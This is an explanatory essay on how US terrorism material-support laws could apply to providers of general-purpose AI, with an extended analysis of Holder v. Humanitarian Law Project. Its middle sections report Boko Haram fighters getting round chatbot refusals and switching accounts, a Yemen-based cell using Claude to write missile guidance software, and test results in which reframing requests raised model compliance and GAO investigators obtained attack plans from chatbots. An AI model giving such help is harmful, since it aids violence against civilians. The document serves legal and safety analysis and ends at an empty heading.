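# Terrorism-support laws and the providers of general-purpose AI

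## The US statutes and what an AI provider supplies

Material-support laws punish people who help terrorists, rather than those who commit the violence themselves. The two main US laws are sections of the federal criminal code, 18 U.S.C. § 2339A and § 2339B. Another section, § 2333, lets victims of terrorism sue for damages. All three date from the 1990s, when helping a terrorist group usually meant sending it money, weapons or recruits.

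A general-purpose AI model produces text, code or images in response to almost any request, and newer ones also carry out tasks on a computer. Its provider, the company that develops the model and offers it to others, may serve millions of people it has never met. Some of them may work for a group on the US government's terrorism list. Whether the provider has broken the law depends on what it supplied, who received it and what the company knew at the time.

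### How a group gets onto the list

The State Department keeps the list of foreign terrorist organizations, or FTOs, under section 219 of the Immigration and Nationality Act. To add a group, the Secretary of State must find that it is foreign, that it engages in terrorism or retains the capability and intent to do so, and that its activity threatens US nationals or US national security, which here includes the country's economic interests. Officials compile a file of classified and public evidence, the Secretary consults the Attorney General and the Treasury Secretary, and Congress gets seven days' notice. The designation takes effect when it is published in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette.

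The published notices are short. In its notice on the Sudanese Muslim Brotherhood, the State Department (2026) recorded a "sufficient factual basis" for the statutory findings and listed several aliases, including the al-Bara' ibn Malik Brigade. The designation also covers the aliases, so a company that checks customers against only the main names will miss some who use an alias.

A group can challenge its designation in the federal appeals court in Washington within 30 days, and after two years it can petition the Secretary to revoke the designation. But the Immigration and Nationality Act bars a person on trial for supporting the group from arguing that the designation was invalid.

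GAO's *Combating Terrorism*, a report from the audit office of Congress, lists three main legal effects of designation. The government can block the group's assets, prosecute its supporters and keep its members out of the country. The sums blocked are often small, and as of 2013 the Treasury had blocked about $22 million from only 7 of the 59 groups then on the list. For a technology company, the risk of prosecution matters far more than the blocking of assets.

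The list has grown quickly since. The Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Terrorist Organization (FTO) List* (2025) put the total at 76 in late February 2025, and the service's September 2025 update put it at 81. About twenty more designations followed. The latest came on 13 November 2026, when the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control marked Los Lorenzanas, a Guatemalan drug-trafficking organisation, as an FTO in its *Counter Narcotics and Counter Terrorism Designations* (2026). That makes roughly 101 groups, if the State Department has removed none since September 2025.

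Drug cartels and gangs account for most of the recent growth. President Trump ordered the change on 20 January 2025, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio determined on 6 February that eight organisations qualified: six Mexican cartels, including the Sinaloa and Jalisco New Generation cartels, and two gangs, MS-13 and Tren de Aragua. Their listings took effect on 20 February, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Designating Cartels and Other Criminal Organizations as Foreign Terrorists* (2025). By the end of the year the State Department had added 25 groups of all kinds, 15 of them active in the Western Hemisphere. The Washington Times (2025) reported that no president had previously added more than six in a year. The Guatemalan listing brought the number of Latin American and Caribbean criminal groups to 22, according to *Trump list of US-designated 'foreign terrorist organizations'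 in Latin America grows to 22* (2026), an Associated Press story published by 95.5 WSB.

The legal basis for these listings is debatable. The immigration statute's definition of terrorist activity includes using firearms and explosives to endanger people, but not "for mere personal monetary gain", and cartels mostly seek profit. The government responds that they also kill officials and control territory. This debate is of little use to a provider, because a defendant cannot contest a designation at trial, even a cartel's. In practice, a provider will struggle to tell which requests come from cartels, because cartels do a great deal of ordinary business. A request for an invoice template or a Spanish translation looks the same whether it comes from a cartel's bookkeeper or a fruit exporter.

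Not every terrorism label triggers § 2339B. Executive Order 13224 lets the State and Treasury departments impose financial sanctions on people and groups as "specially designated global terrorists", and many FTOs also carry that label. In August 2026 the State Department designated three Europe-based groups as transnational terrorist organisations, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *State Department advances Trump crackdown on ‘far-left terrorism’* (2026). They are not on a list of FTOs current to 10 September. If they are subject to sanctions alone, § 2339B does not cover support for them. Sanctions law still forbids most dealings with anyone listed under the order, and the Treasury can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew whom it was dealing with.

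### Support for a designated group: § 2339B

A prosecutor who charges a company under § 2339B has to prove that it knowingly provided material support to a designated group. Attempting or conspiring to do so is also a crime. The U.S. Code's *Providing material support or resources to designated foreign terrorist organizations* requires the defendant to know either that the government has designated the organisation or that the organisation engages or has engaged in terrorism or terrorist activity. A company that had never looked at the State Department's list, but knew from the news that its customer carried out bombings, would meet the knowledge requirement.

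The prosecutor does not have to tie the support to an attack or show that the defendant sympathised with the group. Congress explained why in the findings it passed with the statute in 1996, which say that such organisations are "so tainted by their criminal conduct" that any contribution furthers that conduct. For example, money spent on a clinic frees other money for rifles. The statute has no exemption for sales at the normal price and no minimum amount for support to count as "material".

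An individual faces up to 20 years in prison, or any term up to life if someone dies as a result. The maximum was 10 years until 2001 and 15 until 2015. The offence begins with "whoever", which includes corporations under the general rules for reading federal statutes. A court can fine a company up to $500,000 for each felony, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more. The Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction against anyone who is violating the section or is about to. An injunction might be the faster tool against a provider of a hosted model (one that runs on the provider's or a partner's computers), because it could require the company to cut off a customer before any trial.

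The section applies well beyond US territory. Federal courts have jurisdiction if the offender is a US national or permanent resident, if any part of the offence happens in the United States, if the offence affects interstate or foreign commerce, or if the offender is later found in the country, even when the whole offence took place abroad. A foreign AI company with American customers or servers could easily meet one of these conditions.

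Several limits narrow the offence. A charge of supplying "personnel" requires people who work under the group's direction or control, or who direct it themselves, and the U.S. Code excludes those who act "entirely independently" to advance its aims. Another clause forbids any reading of the section that would abridge First Amendment rights. The section also imposes no general duty to search for terrorists. A bank that finds it holds a designated group's funds must freeze them and report them to the Treasury. Each knowing failure to do so carries a civil penalty of at least $50,000. Software companies have no equivalent duty under § 2339B. However, under the US doctrine of wilful blindness, a company that believes a customer very probably belongs to a designated group, and deliberately avoids confirming it, may still count as knowing it.

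### Support for a terrorist crime: § 2339A

Section 2339A depends on the crime being supported, so the recipient can be anyone, including a lone attacker with no ties to any organisation. The prosecutor must show that the defendant provided material support, or disguised its nature, location, source or ownership, knowing or intending that it would be used to prepare or carry out one of many listed federal offences, or to conceal an escape afterwards. The list includes attacks with biological weapons, conspiracies to murder people abroad, the destruction of energy facilities and the use of weapons of mass destruction. It does not include ordinary murder under state law, so § 2339A may not cover support for a shooting, even one that shocks the country.

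The maximum sentence under § 2339A is 15 years, or up to life if a death results, according to CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces the federal code. In 2001 Congress deleted words that limited the offence to conduct within the United States, but § 2339A, unlike § 2339B, has no detailed list of jurisdictional grounds.

The hard part for a prosecutor is proving the provider's mental state. Section 2339A requires the provider to know or intend that its support will serve a listed crime. If a user asks a chatbot how to culture a particular bacterium, the provider's knowledge that some people misuse biology would not be enough. If a designated group buys a subscription to polish its press releases, § 2339A does not apply because no listed crime is involved, but § 2339B could apply if the provider knew who the customer was.

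### What counts as material support

Both offences use the definition in § 2339A(b). The U.S. Code (2022) begins it with "any property, tangible or intangible, or service", followed by examples ranging from cash and lodging to explosives, transport, forged papers and communications equipment. The opening words matter most for AI. A file of model parameters is at least plausibly intangible property, and access to a model over the internet looks like a service. Some outputs would also fit a narrower category. For example, a usable scan of a fake passport produced by an image model would be false identification. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court considered how far "service" extends to speech and confined the word to activity in concert with the group.

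Two of the examples have their own definitions, which FindLaw's *Providing material support to terrorists* (2024) reproduces. "Training" is "instruction or teaching designed to impart a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge". Under this definition, a lesson in how to fly one model of drone with a payload attached is training, while an explanation of why aircraft stay up is general knowledge. Chatbots move between the two within a single conversation, often because the user keeps asking for more detail. A provider can also dispute the word "designed", arguing that it built a tool for general use and designed no lesson for anyone. A prosecutor can reply that the output is a step-by-step lesson in a specific skill, whatever the company intended when it trained the model.

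"Expert advice or assistance" covers any help that draws on "scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge". Harmless advice can qualify because the definition depends on the type of knowledge used, and there is no exception for knowledge that anyone could find in a library. Much of what people ask a model for, such as debugging code, reading a contract or choosing a statistical test, draws on specialised knowledge in this sense. It is less clear whether advice from a machine counts, but the wording does not require the adviser to be human.

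The statute defines "personnel" as one or more "individuals". In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), the Supreme Court read "individual" in another statute, the Torture Victim Protection Act, to mean a human being. An AI agent working for a designated group is therefore probably not personnel, but its work could still count as a service.

The definition of material support has narrow exceptions for medicine and religious materials. Courts have read "medicine" to cover medical substances but not medical care. In 2011 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Rafiq Sabir, an American doctor who had agreed to treat wounded al-Qaeda fighters, and held that the exception did not cover a doctor's services. A chatbot's advice to a fighter on dressing a wound would be hard to fit within the exception for the same reason. In 1996 Congress replaced a broader exception, for humanitarian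 aid to people not directly involved in violations, with the present ones.

The remaining exception is government approval. Nobody can be prosecuted under § 2339B over personnel, training or expert advice if the Secretary of State approved that support with the Attorney General's agreement. The Secretary may not approve anything that the group could use for terrorist activity, a condition that is hard for a general-purpose model to meet. The exception covers only those three categories, so a provider with approval to give expert advice might still face a charge of supplying a service.

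### Suits by victims: § 2333

Section 2333 lets US nationals sue if an act of international terrorism has injured their person, property or business. Their estates, survivors and heirs can also sue. The act must be violent or dangerous to human life, must break criminal law (or be conduct that would if it took place in the United States), and must appear intended to intimidate civilians or sway a government. It must also take place mainly outside the United States or cross national borders, for instance in its planning or its targets. Plaintiffs who win recover three times their damages, plus legal costs and lawyers' fees. Plaintiffs generally have ten years to file.

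For most of its history the statute did not expressly cover people who only helped the attackers, and several appeals courts refused to read such liability into it. Victims had to argue that the bank or charity they were suing had itself committed an act of international terrorism, and that their injuries happened "by reason of" that act. Congress changed this in 2016 with the Justice Against Sponsors of Terrorism Act (JASTA), which it passed over President Obama's veto. The new subsection, § 2333(d), allows suits against the attacker's co-conspirators and against anyone who aids and abets the attack by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". A group that was already designated at the time must have committed, planned or authorised the attack.

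Technology companies now appear as defendants in terrorism suits because of JASTA. The Supreme Court set a demanding test for "knowingly" and "substantial" in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Online services also invoke Section 230, which stops courts from treating them as the publisher of information someone else provided, but it is no defence to a federal criminal charge.

| Route | Who brings the case | What the support must be linked to | Mental state | Consequence |
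|---|---|---|---|---|
| § 2339B | Federal prosecutors | A designated group; no attack necessary | Knowingly providing support, and knowing of the designation or of the group's terrorism | Up to 20 years in prison, or up to life if a death results; fines |
| § 2339A | Federal prosecutors | A listed terrorist crime, or an escape after one; no designated group necessary | Knowing or intending that the support will serve that crime | Up to 15 years in prison, or up to life if a death results; fines |
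| § 2333 | Injured US nationals, their estates, survivors or heirs | An act of international terrorism; for aiding and abetting, one that a designated group committed, planned or authorised | For aiding and abetting, knowingly giving substantial assistance | Three times the damages, plus costs and lawyers' fees |

### How models reach users, and what the provider can see

A designated group can obtain the same model in several ways, and the provider has much more information in some cases than in others. Every route to liability in the table depends on what the defendant knew, so how the model is supplied may matter more than how capable it is.

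Most people use a model through a chat account on a website or app, and the model runs on the provider's servers. The provider can store each request and output alongside an email address, an IP address and perhaps a phone number and payment card. It can run software that flags dangerous conversations, refuse a single request or close the account. It usually cannot be sure who the user is, because people register with throwaway email addresses, hide their location and use other people's cards, and some services don't require an account.

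The clues in a conversation are seldom conclusive either. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FTO Logos and Emblems, as of July 2026* (2026) is a chart of designated groups' insignia. According to its introduction, finding one of these emblems on someone's device may help justify concluding that the person supports the group or consumes its messaging. A provider could search uploaded pictures for the same emblems, but many of the matches would come from journalists and graduate students researching the groups.

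A chat account is also an ongoing service. If a provider has unknowingly served a member of a designated group for a year, its legal position changes when it learns of the membership from a credible report, because each answer after that is knowing support.

Businesses more often use a programming interface, or API, through which their own software sends requests to the model. The provider's customer is then the developer of, say, a translation app. The provider sees the text and the developer's access key, but often not the name of the app's user. Some business customers negotiate terms under which the provider stores nothing, and when a cloud company resells the model, the records may stay with the cloud company. Revoking the key stops a user's misuse but also cuts off every other user of the app, so a provider may start by asking the developer to remove the person responsible. If a designated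 group is using the app, the developer deals with it more directly than the provider does, and may be the only one of the two with enough information to know.

An agent is a model that pursues a goal for the user by searching the web, writing and running code, filling in forms and sending messages, sometimes for hours. If the model is hosted, the provider can see much of this activity, because each step and its result pass back through the model, and it can stop a run partway through. But the agent acts on other people's systems, and a payment or an intrusion may be complete before anyone reviews the log. Agents also make it harder for a provider to argue that it only supplied information. If a company's system registers web domains for a designated group and moves the group's files, the company has done work for the group that is naturally called a "service".

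The provider of an open-weight model publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone can run a copy on their own hardware. The provider may know how many people download the model, but not if copies circulate through other sites. It cannot read requests, close accounts or recall copies. A licence that forbids terrorist use will not deter terrorists. Training can make a model refuse dangerous requests, but a user with modest skill can often remove the refusals with further training.

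So for open weights, the legal question is about the act of publication. Section 2339B requires that the defendant knowingly provide support *to* a designated group. Releasing a file to the whole world, expecting a few such groups to download it, is very different from sending it to one of them, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove the necessary knowledge. However, the statute has no express exception for public release, and this argument covers only the release. If the provider's engineers later helped a customer they knew to be a designated group install or tune the model, that help would be a separate act and a fairly ordinary case of expert assistance.

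## Boko Haram's reported use of commercial chatbots

The most detailed public evidence of a designated group using general-purpose AI concerns Boko Haram, a jihadist movement that has fought the Nigerian state since 2009. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy, interviewed former members and published the results in July 2026 as *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*. The title quotes a former commander. Most earlier research on terrorists and AI looked at propaganda, which outsiders can collect online. Juelich found that fighters had used chatbots at every stage of military activity, according to ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*.

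Boko Haram has split into two rival factions, and both are on the US list. Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) follows Islamic State, while Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS) kept the movement's original name. The State Department's November 2013 designation of Boko Haram covers JAS, and the department added ISWAP in February 2018.

### What former members described

Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in northeast Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, ADF Magazine reported. Such people seldom talk to researchers about this subject. Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade but said that getting them to talk still took a lot of trust-building, according to MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram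 use AI for acts of terror* (2026), which reproduces a France 24 story.

The interviewees named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. All come from American companies except DeepSeek, which is Chinese. Members used them before attacks to identify captured military equipment, fix weapons and improve explosive devices. They asked for tactical advice during operations and asked afterwards what had gone wrong. *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (Washington Examiner, 2026) quotes one former fighter as telling Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." Another recalled an attack in which the group sent 200 fighters and lost 60. He said AI helped them learn that sending 20 sometimes made more sense.

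Foreign operatives came to the camps to teach selected commanders. Former ISWAP members described repeated sessions between 2023 and 2025, including one for around 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. Former JAS members said they had learned through different jihadist contacts. The training came with laptops that had encryption software and a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location, according to *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026).

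Both factions then set up specialist AI units behind the front line. The units asked the chatbots questions, turned the answers into advice for the chain of command and trained other commanders. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools and had to pass their questions up. In an interview with the news agency AFP, carried in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, Juelich said the groups had "really institutionalised it".

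The units also managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, with help from contacts outside Nigeria who had links to Islamic State. HSToday's summary of the testimony does not establish that Islamic State paid for the subscriptions, or show whose names and cards the companies had on file.

A provider would have found this arrangement hard to spot, because it would have seen a few busy accounts and many questions that looked like those of a mechanic or a student. But other requests concerned explosives design and attack planning, which safeguards are meant to block, and the chatbots sometimes refused them. Trained members said they could often get around a refusal, and that they switched accounts when a company blocked one or when it became risky to use. Each refusal or blocked account suggests that the provider's systems had detected something, but an automatic refusal does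 not mean that any employee read the conversation or identified the user.

### How far the testimony goes

Juelich relies on interviewees' memories, which are much weaker evidence than chat logs or account records. Former fighters may exaggerate, or may credit a chatbot with an idea that a trainer gave them. Some accounts may also be second-hand. One interviewee said that whenever "they" did not understand something, "they would ask the AI", which sounds like someone outside the AI unit describing it. Most members were outside the unit because the factions restricted access.

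Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates the interviews to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, while the Washington Examiner puts them in 2025 and 2026. Either way, most of the evidence concerns old models, because the interviewees last took part in the groups in 2024, according to ADF Magazine. The chatbots of 2024 were much weaker than today's and had different safeguards. Juelich did not test whether the same methods would work on current models.

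She also did not measure how much AI improved the factions' fighting, or claim that it enabled any attack they could not otherwise have carried out. Some interviewees were open to the idea of mass-casualty weapons, but the uses of AI they described were all conventional.

The central finding, that both factions used commercial chatbots in an organised way, is still fairly convincing because members of the two rival groups, who had different trainers, gave similar accounts. The details of any one bomb or battle are much less certain.

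### What Anthropic disclosed

A company's own account of misuse is better evidence of what a provider can know. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic describes these as its most notable and novel cases, so they do not show how common such misuse is. The overview mentions suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors, propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals, but not terrorist organisations. However, one of the cases may involve a designated group.

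According to Naharnet's *Anthropic says Yemen fighters used AI to seek guided weapons* (2026), Anthropic said it had found "a cell of threat actors based in northern Yemen" running three weapons programmes. These were for a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a target range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a missile with several variants, one of them hypersonic. The cell used Claude to write guidance and control software that would otherwise have required a team of engineers.

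Anthropic had no evidence that the cell ever fielded a working weapon. It learned that a test of the guided rocket had failed when the users returned to ask Claude why, El Deeb (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI*. The company blocked the accounts once it identified them.

Anthropic did not say who the users were. The Houthis, an Iran-backed movement, control northern Yemen. The State Department designated them in March 2025 under their formal name, Ansarallah. It seems very unlikely that anyone could run three missile programmes there without the Houthis' knowledge. But Hazam al-Assad, a member of the movement's political bureau, told the Associated Press that it was "unreasonable and illogical" to think they would rely on open sources to develop weapons.

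The case shows how much a provider of a hosted model can learn about its users. Anthropic knew roughly where the users were, what they were building and how one of their tests had gone. It learned this from their use of its product and has mentioned no informant or tip. It did not publicly establish whether they belonged to a designated group, and liability under § 2339B depends on that fact.

Anthropic said that it shares intelligence about such cases with the authorities and other companies "where appropriate". Such a warning could also affect what the recipient knows. If one provider tells a competitor that an email address belongs to a missile engineer in northern Yemen, the competitor can no longer treat an account with that address as ordinary.

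### Tests of newer models

Juelich's interviews and the Yemen case involve people who set out to misuse chatbots, and give little idea of how often a model helps when asked. Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit, tried to measure this by putting almost 2,500 prompts, drawn from real terrorist uses, to 27 leading models. In *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*, published on 1 July 2026, it judged that about a third of the responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find.

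The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they began with a refusal and then supplied the content. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those in some other weapons categories. When the testers changed the stated purpose of a request but kept the technical content the same, compliance rose from 17% to 42%.

Results also varied widely between models, so the average is a poor guide to any one provider. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. Two models from the French company Mistral ranked near the bottom, along with two open-weight models whose safety training had been removed. Those two modified models complied with 89% and 100% of requests, and the overall average includes both.

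Tech Against Terrorism regards its results as a minimum. Each test was a single question in English, and the prompts covered 26 of the 151 uses it has catalogued. However, the testers judged which answers were "usable", and nobody tried to carry out the instructions. In research the organisation has published since, three in five models failed its safety test, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

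The group also keeps a tracker of public cases in which AI gave practical help with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. By July it listed more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. A death is linked if the attacker used AI, which does not show that the use of AI caused it. The tracker is also much broader than the law on designated groups, since it includes mass violence by people who may have had no ties to any organisation.

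Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) how people could misuse commercial AI. In spring 2026, GAO investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four chatbots produced plans for a terrorist attack in the United States, each in under 12 hours, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026). Two of the plans were for mass-casualty bombings and two were for attacks on the electrical grid. They included specific targets, locations, timing and methods.

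GAO considered the plans viable, but nobody tested them. Its results are a useful supplement to Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, which asked single questions, because GAO's investigators could keep trying for hours. Claude was among the safest models on the benchmark but still produced a plan for GAO. Boko Haram's AI units, as Juelich describes them, worked more like GAO's investigators, in that they had time and training and tried again after a refusal.

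GAO published its report on 18 November 2026, with replies from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. The companies largely said they were continuing to refine their platforms to keep them secure. Hassan will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January and has promised that one of its first hearings will be on AI risks.

After the report, none of the four companies can plausibly say it was unaware that its product could help plan an attack. But a company can have this general knowledge without knowing that any particular customer is a terrorist.

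### How much the help matters

Some analysts doubt that AI will change terrorism very much. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". It thinks terrorists will mostly adopt commercial and open-source tools as these become part of everyday software, and it quotes a warning that many claims about AI and terrorism rest on speculative worst cases. Analysts and US officials similarly told The New York Times, in a passage reposted by the link blog skybrian, that AI is unlikely to transform terrorism overnight because terrorist organisations tend to be cautious and selective about new technology.

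Both sides have some historical support. *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats*, a May 2026 article in the West Point journal *CTC Sentinel*, describes how television let terrorists show their attacks to the world and how digital technology later let them build global networks. These changes were large, but they mainly affected publicity and organisation. They did not by themselves make bombs more powerful or ambushes better planned, the kind of help that Juelich's interviewees described.

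Juelich argues that researchers have underestimated how fast and how widely terrorist groups adopt AI, while the sceptics are mostly discussing its effect, so they disagree less than it first appears. A group can use a chatbot every day and become only slightly more dangerous. Most of what the former members described, such as stronger explosives and smaller assault parties, is gradual improvement of this kind. The Yemen case goes further, because the software would normally have required a team of engineers, but the one known test failed. Settling the question would require comparing a group's attacks before and after it adopted AI and separating the chatbot's contribution from that of better weapons, foreign trainers and experience, which nobody has done for Boko Haram.

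It is no defence under § 2339B that a chatbot helped the group only modestly. But if victims sued the company that provides it for aiding and abetting, the company could use the sceptics' arguments to deny that its assistance was "substantial".

GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, argues that AI companies concentrate on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, powerful explosives, cyberattacks and models that escape control, and give too little attention to terrorists. Tech Against Terrorism makes a similar complaint about the security reviews that Western governments want before a model's release. If the sceptics are right that the help is mostly gradual, many of the requests will be about subjects such as damaged rifles and troop numbers, and a system built to catch a biological weapon could easily miss them.

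## Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project and advice to designated groups

The leading case on advice to designated groups is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The plaintiffs wanted to teach members of one such group how to settle disputes peacefully, and the Court held that Congress could make that teaching a crime. A chatbot also gives specialised advice to whoever asks, so a prosecution over a model's output would probably start from this decision.

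### The plaintiffs and what they wanted to teach

In 1997 the Secretary of State designated 30 groups as foreign terrorist organizations. They included the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which wanted a Kurdish state in southeastern Turkey, and the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE), which wanted a Tamil state in Sri Lanka. Both did political and humanitarian work but were also extremely violent. The US government said the PKK's insurgency had killed more than 22,000 people. In 1996 an LTTE truck bomb killed 100 people at the central bank in Colombo.

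The Humanitarian Law Project, a human rights organisation with consultative status at the United Nations, sued in 1998 with a Tamil doctor, five Tamil non-profits and its own president, Ralph Fertig, a retired administrative law judge. The plaintiffs had supported the two groups' peaceful activities before § 2339B existed and wanted to do so again, but feared prosecution.

The Humanitarian Law Project and Fertig planned to train PKK members to resolve disputes through humanitarian and international law and to petition bodies such as the United Nations for relief. They also planned to campaign for the Kurds in Turkey. The Tamil plaintiffs had hoped to help the LTTE claim tsunami aid and negotiate a peace agreement, but Sri Lanka's army defeated the LTTE before the Supreme Court heard the case. That left the Tamil plaintiffs with only their plan for political advocacy.

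The litigation took 12 years, partly because Congress kept changing the law. In 2001 Congress added "expert advice or assistance" to the list of material support. In 2004 it added "service", defined the disputed terms and spelled out what a defendant must know. The lower courts still found several of the terms too vague to apply to the plaintiffs. On 21 June 2010 the Supreme Court reversed them on that point, and it voted six to three to uphold the law as applied to the plaintiffs' plans.

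### How the Court read the statute

The plaintiffs argued that the Court could avoid the constitutional questions by applying § 2339B to speech only when the speaker intends to further a group's illegal activities. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, rejected this because Congress had required only knowledge of the group's designation or of its terrorism. The neighbouring offences, §§ 2339A and 2339C, refer to knowing or intending how the support will be used, but § 2339B does not. Nothing in the text suggested that the requirement changes when the support is speech. A teacher who hopes to end a group's violence therefore still commits the offence if he knows that the group is designated or engages in terrorism.

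The plaintiffs also argued that the terms were too vague. A criminal law violates the Fifth Amendment if it does not give a person of ordinary intelligence fair notice of what it forbids. The Court considered only whether the terms were vague as applied to the plaintiffs' own plans. It held that lessons in using international law impart a "specific skill" and that advice on petitioning the United Nations draws on "specialized knowledge". The plaintiffs had also described their plans as "training" and "expert advice". They raised harder examples, such as a geography course, but Roberts replied that they were not proposing to teach one. A defendant whose own case is borderline could therefore still argue that the terms are vague.

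The plaintiffs worried that the word "service" might cover their political campaigning. Roberts began with a dictionary, which defines a service as work done at another's command or for another's benefit. The statute also forbids providing a service "to" a designated group, and "to" implies a connection with the group. Congress had expressly excluded independent activity from the definition of "personnel", and that exclusion would be pointless if "service" covered the same activity. The Court concluded that "service" covers advocacy in coordination with a designated group or at its direction, but not independent advocacy. An American can praise the PKK, write articles for its cause and even join it, as long as he does not give it material support.

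### Why peaceful help can be a crime

The government argued that § 2339B regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally, so the Court should review it leniently, as it had once reviewed a ban on burning draft cards. The majority disagreed because whether the plaintiffs could speak to the PKK depended on what they planned to say. The law therefore restricted speech based on its content and required more demanding review.

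The law survived that review mainly because the majority accepted that peaceful help makes terrorism easier. If outsiders provide something a group would otherwise have to pay for, the group can spend that money on violence. Elena Kagan, who argued the case for the government and is now a justice, told the Court that "when you help Hezbollah build homes, you are also helping Hezbollah build bombs" (quoted in Evelyn Douek, *The Long Online Shadow of the Material Support Law*, 2025).

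Outside help can also make a group look legitimate, which makes it easier to recruit members and raise money. And it can damage relations with allies. Turkey was fighting the PKK and would take little reassurance from the fact that Americans were helping only with the group's peaceful activities.

The evidence for this was fairly general. It included Congress's finding that any contribution to these groups furthers their crimes, and a State Department official's statement that they keep no "firewalls" between their charitable and violent activities. The majority did not require proof that the plaintiffs' lessons would contribute to an attack. It said judges must decide for themselves what the First Amendment means, but should respect the government's factual conclusions about foreign threats. It suggested that the PKK might use the lessons to open negotiations and buy time before new attacks,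 or to win "relief" from the United Nations that could include money.

The holding is narrower than this reasoning. Roberts wrote that future applications of the statute to speech might be unconstitutional, and that the Court was not approving any ban on independent speech, even speech that benefits a terrorist group. He also wrote that the Court was not suggesting Congress could impose the same ban on support for domestic organisations.

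### Breyer's dissent

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor, agreed that the statute was not too vague but thought the First Amendment protected the plaintiffs' teaching and advocacy. All of it concerned politics and lawful ways of pursuing political aims, which usually receive the strongest protection. He argued that coordinating with a group could not remove that protection, because the Constitution also protects association. During the Cold War, the Court had protected Communist Party members who did not share the party's unlawful aims, even though it accepted findings that the party sought to overthrow the government by force.

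Breyer then questioned whether the plaintiffs' help would free up any resources. Gifts of money, food or computer training plainly could, but he did not see an obvious way that teaching a group to petition the United Nations would. The government's evidence dealt mostly with money and goods. The "relief" the plaintiffs had in mind was recognition under the Geneva Conventions, not money that a group could spend on weapons.

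Justice Breyer thought the argument about legitimacy was too broad, because it would also justify a ban on independent advocacy, which the majority said the law did not prohibit. Speaking on a group's behalf will often, perhaps always, make it look more legitimate, and praise from an independent outsider probably does so more than praise the group has helped to arrange. He thought the worry about insincere negotiations was just as broad, because people can misuse almost anything they are taught.

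Breyer would have read the statute more narrowly when the support consists of pure speech or association. Prosecutors would have to prove that the defendant intended to help the group's terrorism or knew that the support was significantly likely to do so. Deliberately avoiding that knowledge would also be enough, but knowing only that the support might make the group look legitimate would not. He argued that the text allowed this reading because "material" can mean "of real importance". The majority answered that Congress had put a similar requirement in § 2339A and left it out of § 2339B. It added that help with a group's lawful work makes it easier for the group to attract money and goods.

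The majority has the better reading of the text, because § 2339B says exactly what a defendant must know. Breyer's criticism of the evidence is harder to answer. He pointed out that the majority's only support for its fear of insincere negotiations was a book the government had not cited, which described how the PKK once suspended its armed struggle and later resumed it.

### Expert advice from a model

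Under the majority's reading, people may share general or unspecialised knowledge even with the PKK. A chatbot's explanation of how a carburettor works probably counts as such knowledge. But suppose a fighter writes that his motorcycle stalls in deep sand, lists the spare parts in the camp and receives a repair plan. The plan easily fits the definition of expert advice because it applies technical knowledge to one person's problem, as a mechanic would.

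A provider would gain little by pointing out that the same information is in any repair manual. Books on international law are also widely available, and the Court did not ask whether PKK members could have learned it from them.

The provider's better argument is that running a service open to everyone differs from teaching a group. Douek draws this distinction for social media, where a platform that fails to remove a designated group's account does much less than the plaintiffs proposed to do. When her essay appeared in March 2025, no court had decided how § 2339B applies to such accounts. David Cole, who represented the plaintiffs, once said that Twitter was "for all practical purposes" a common carrier, a business like a telephone company that serves everyone and is not held responsible for its customers' crimes. The ACLU replied that Twitter was not legally a common carrier.

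A chatbot provider falls between Twitter and the Humanitarian Law Project. Anyone can open an account, as on Twitter, but a model composes a new answer to each question, whereas Twitter carries messages that its users write. The more closely the answer fits the user's circumstances, the more it resembles the individual training that the Court considered. Courts would probably treat a detailed, tailored answer as expert advice, so the provider's stronger defence is that it did not know who was asking.

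### Coordination when no employee knows

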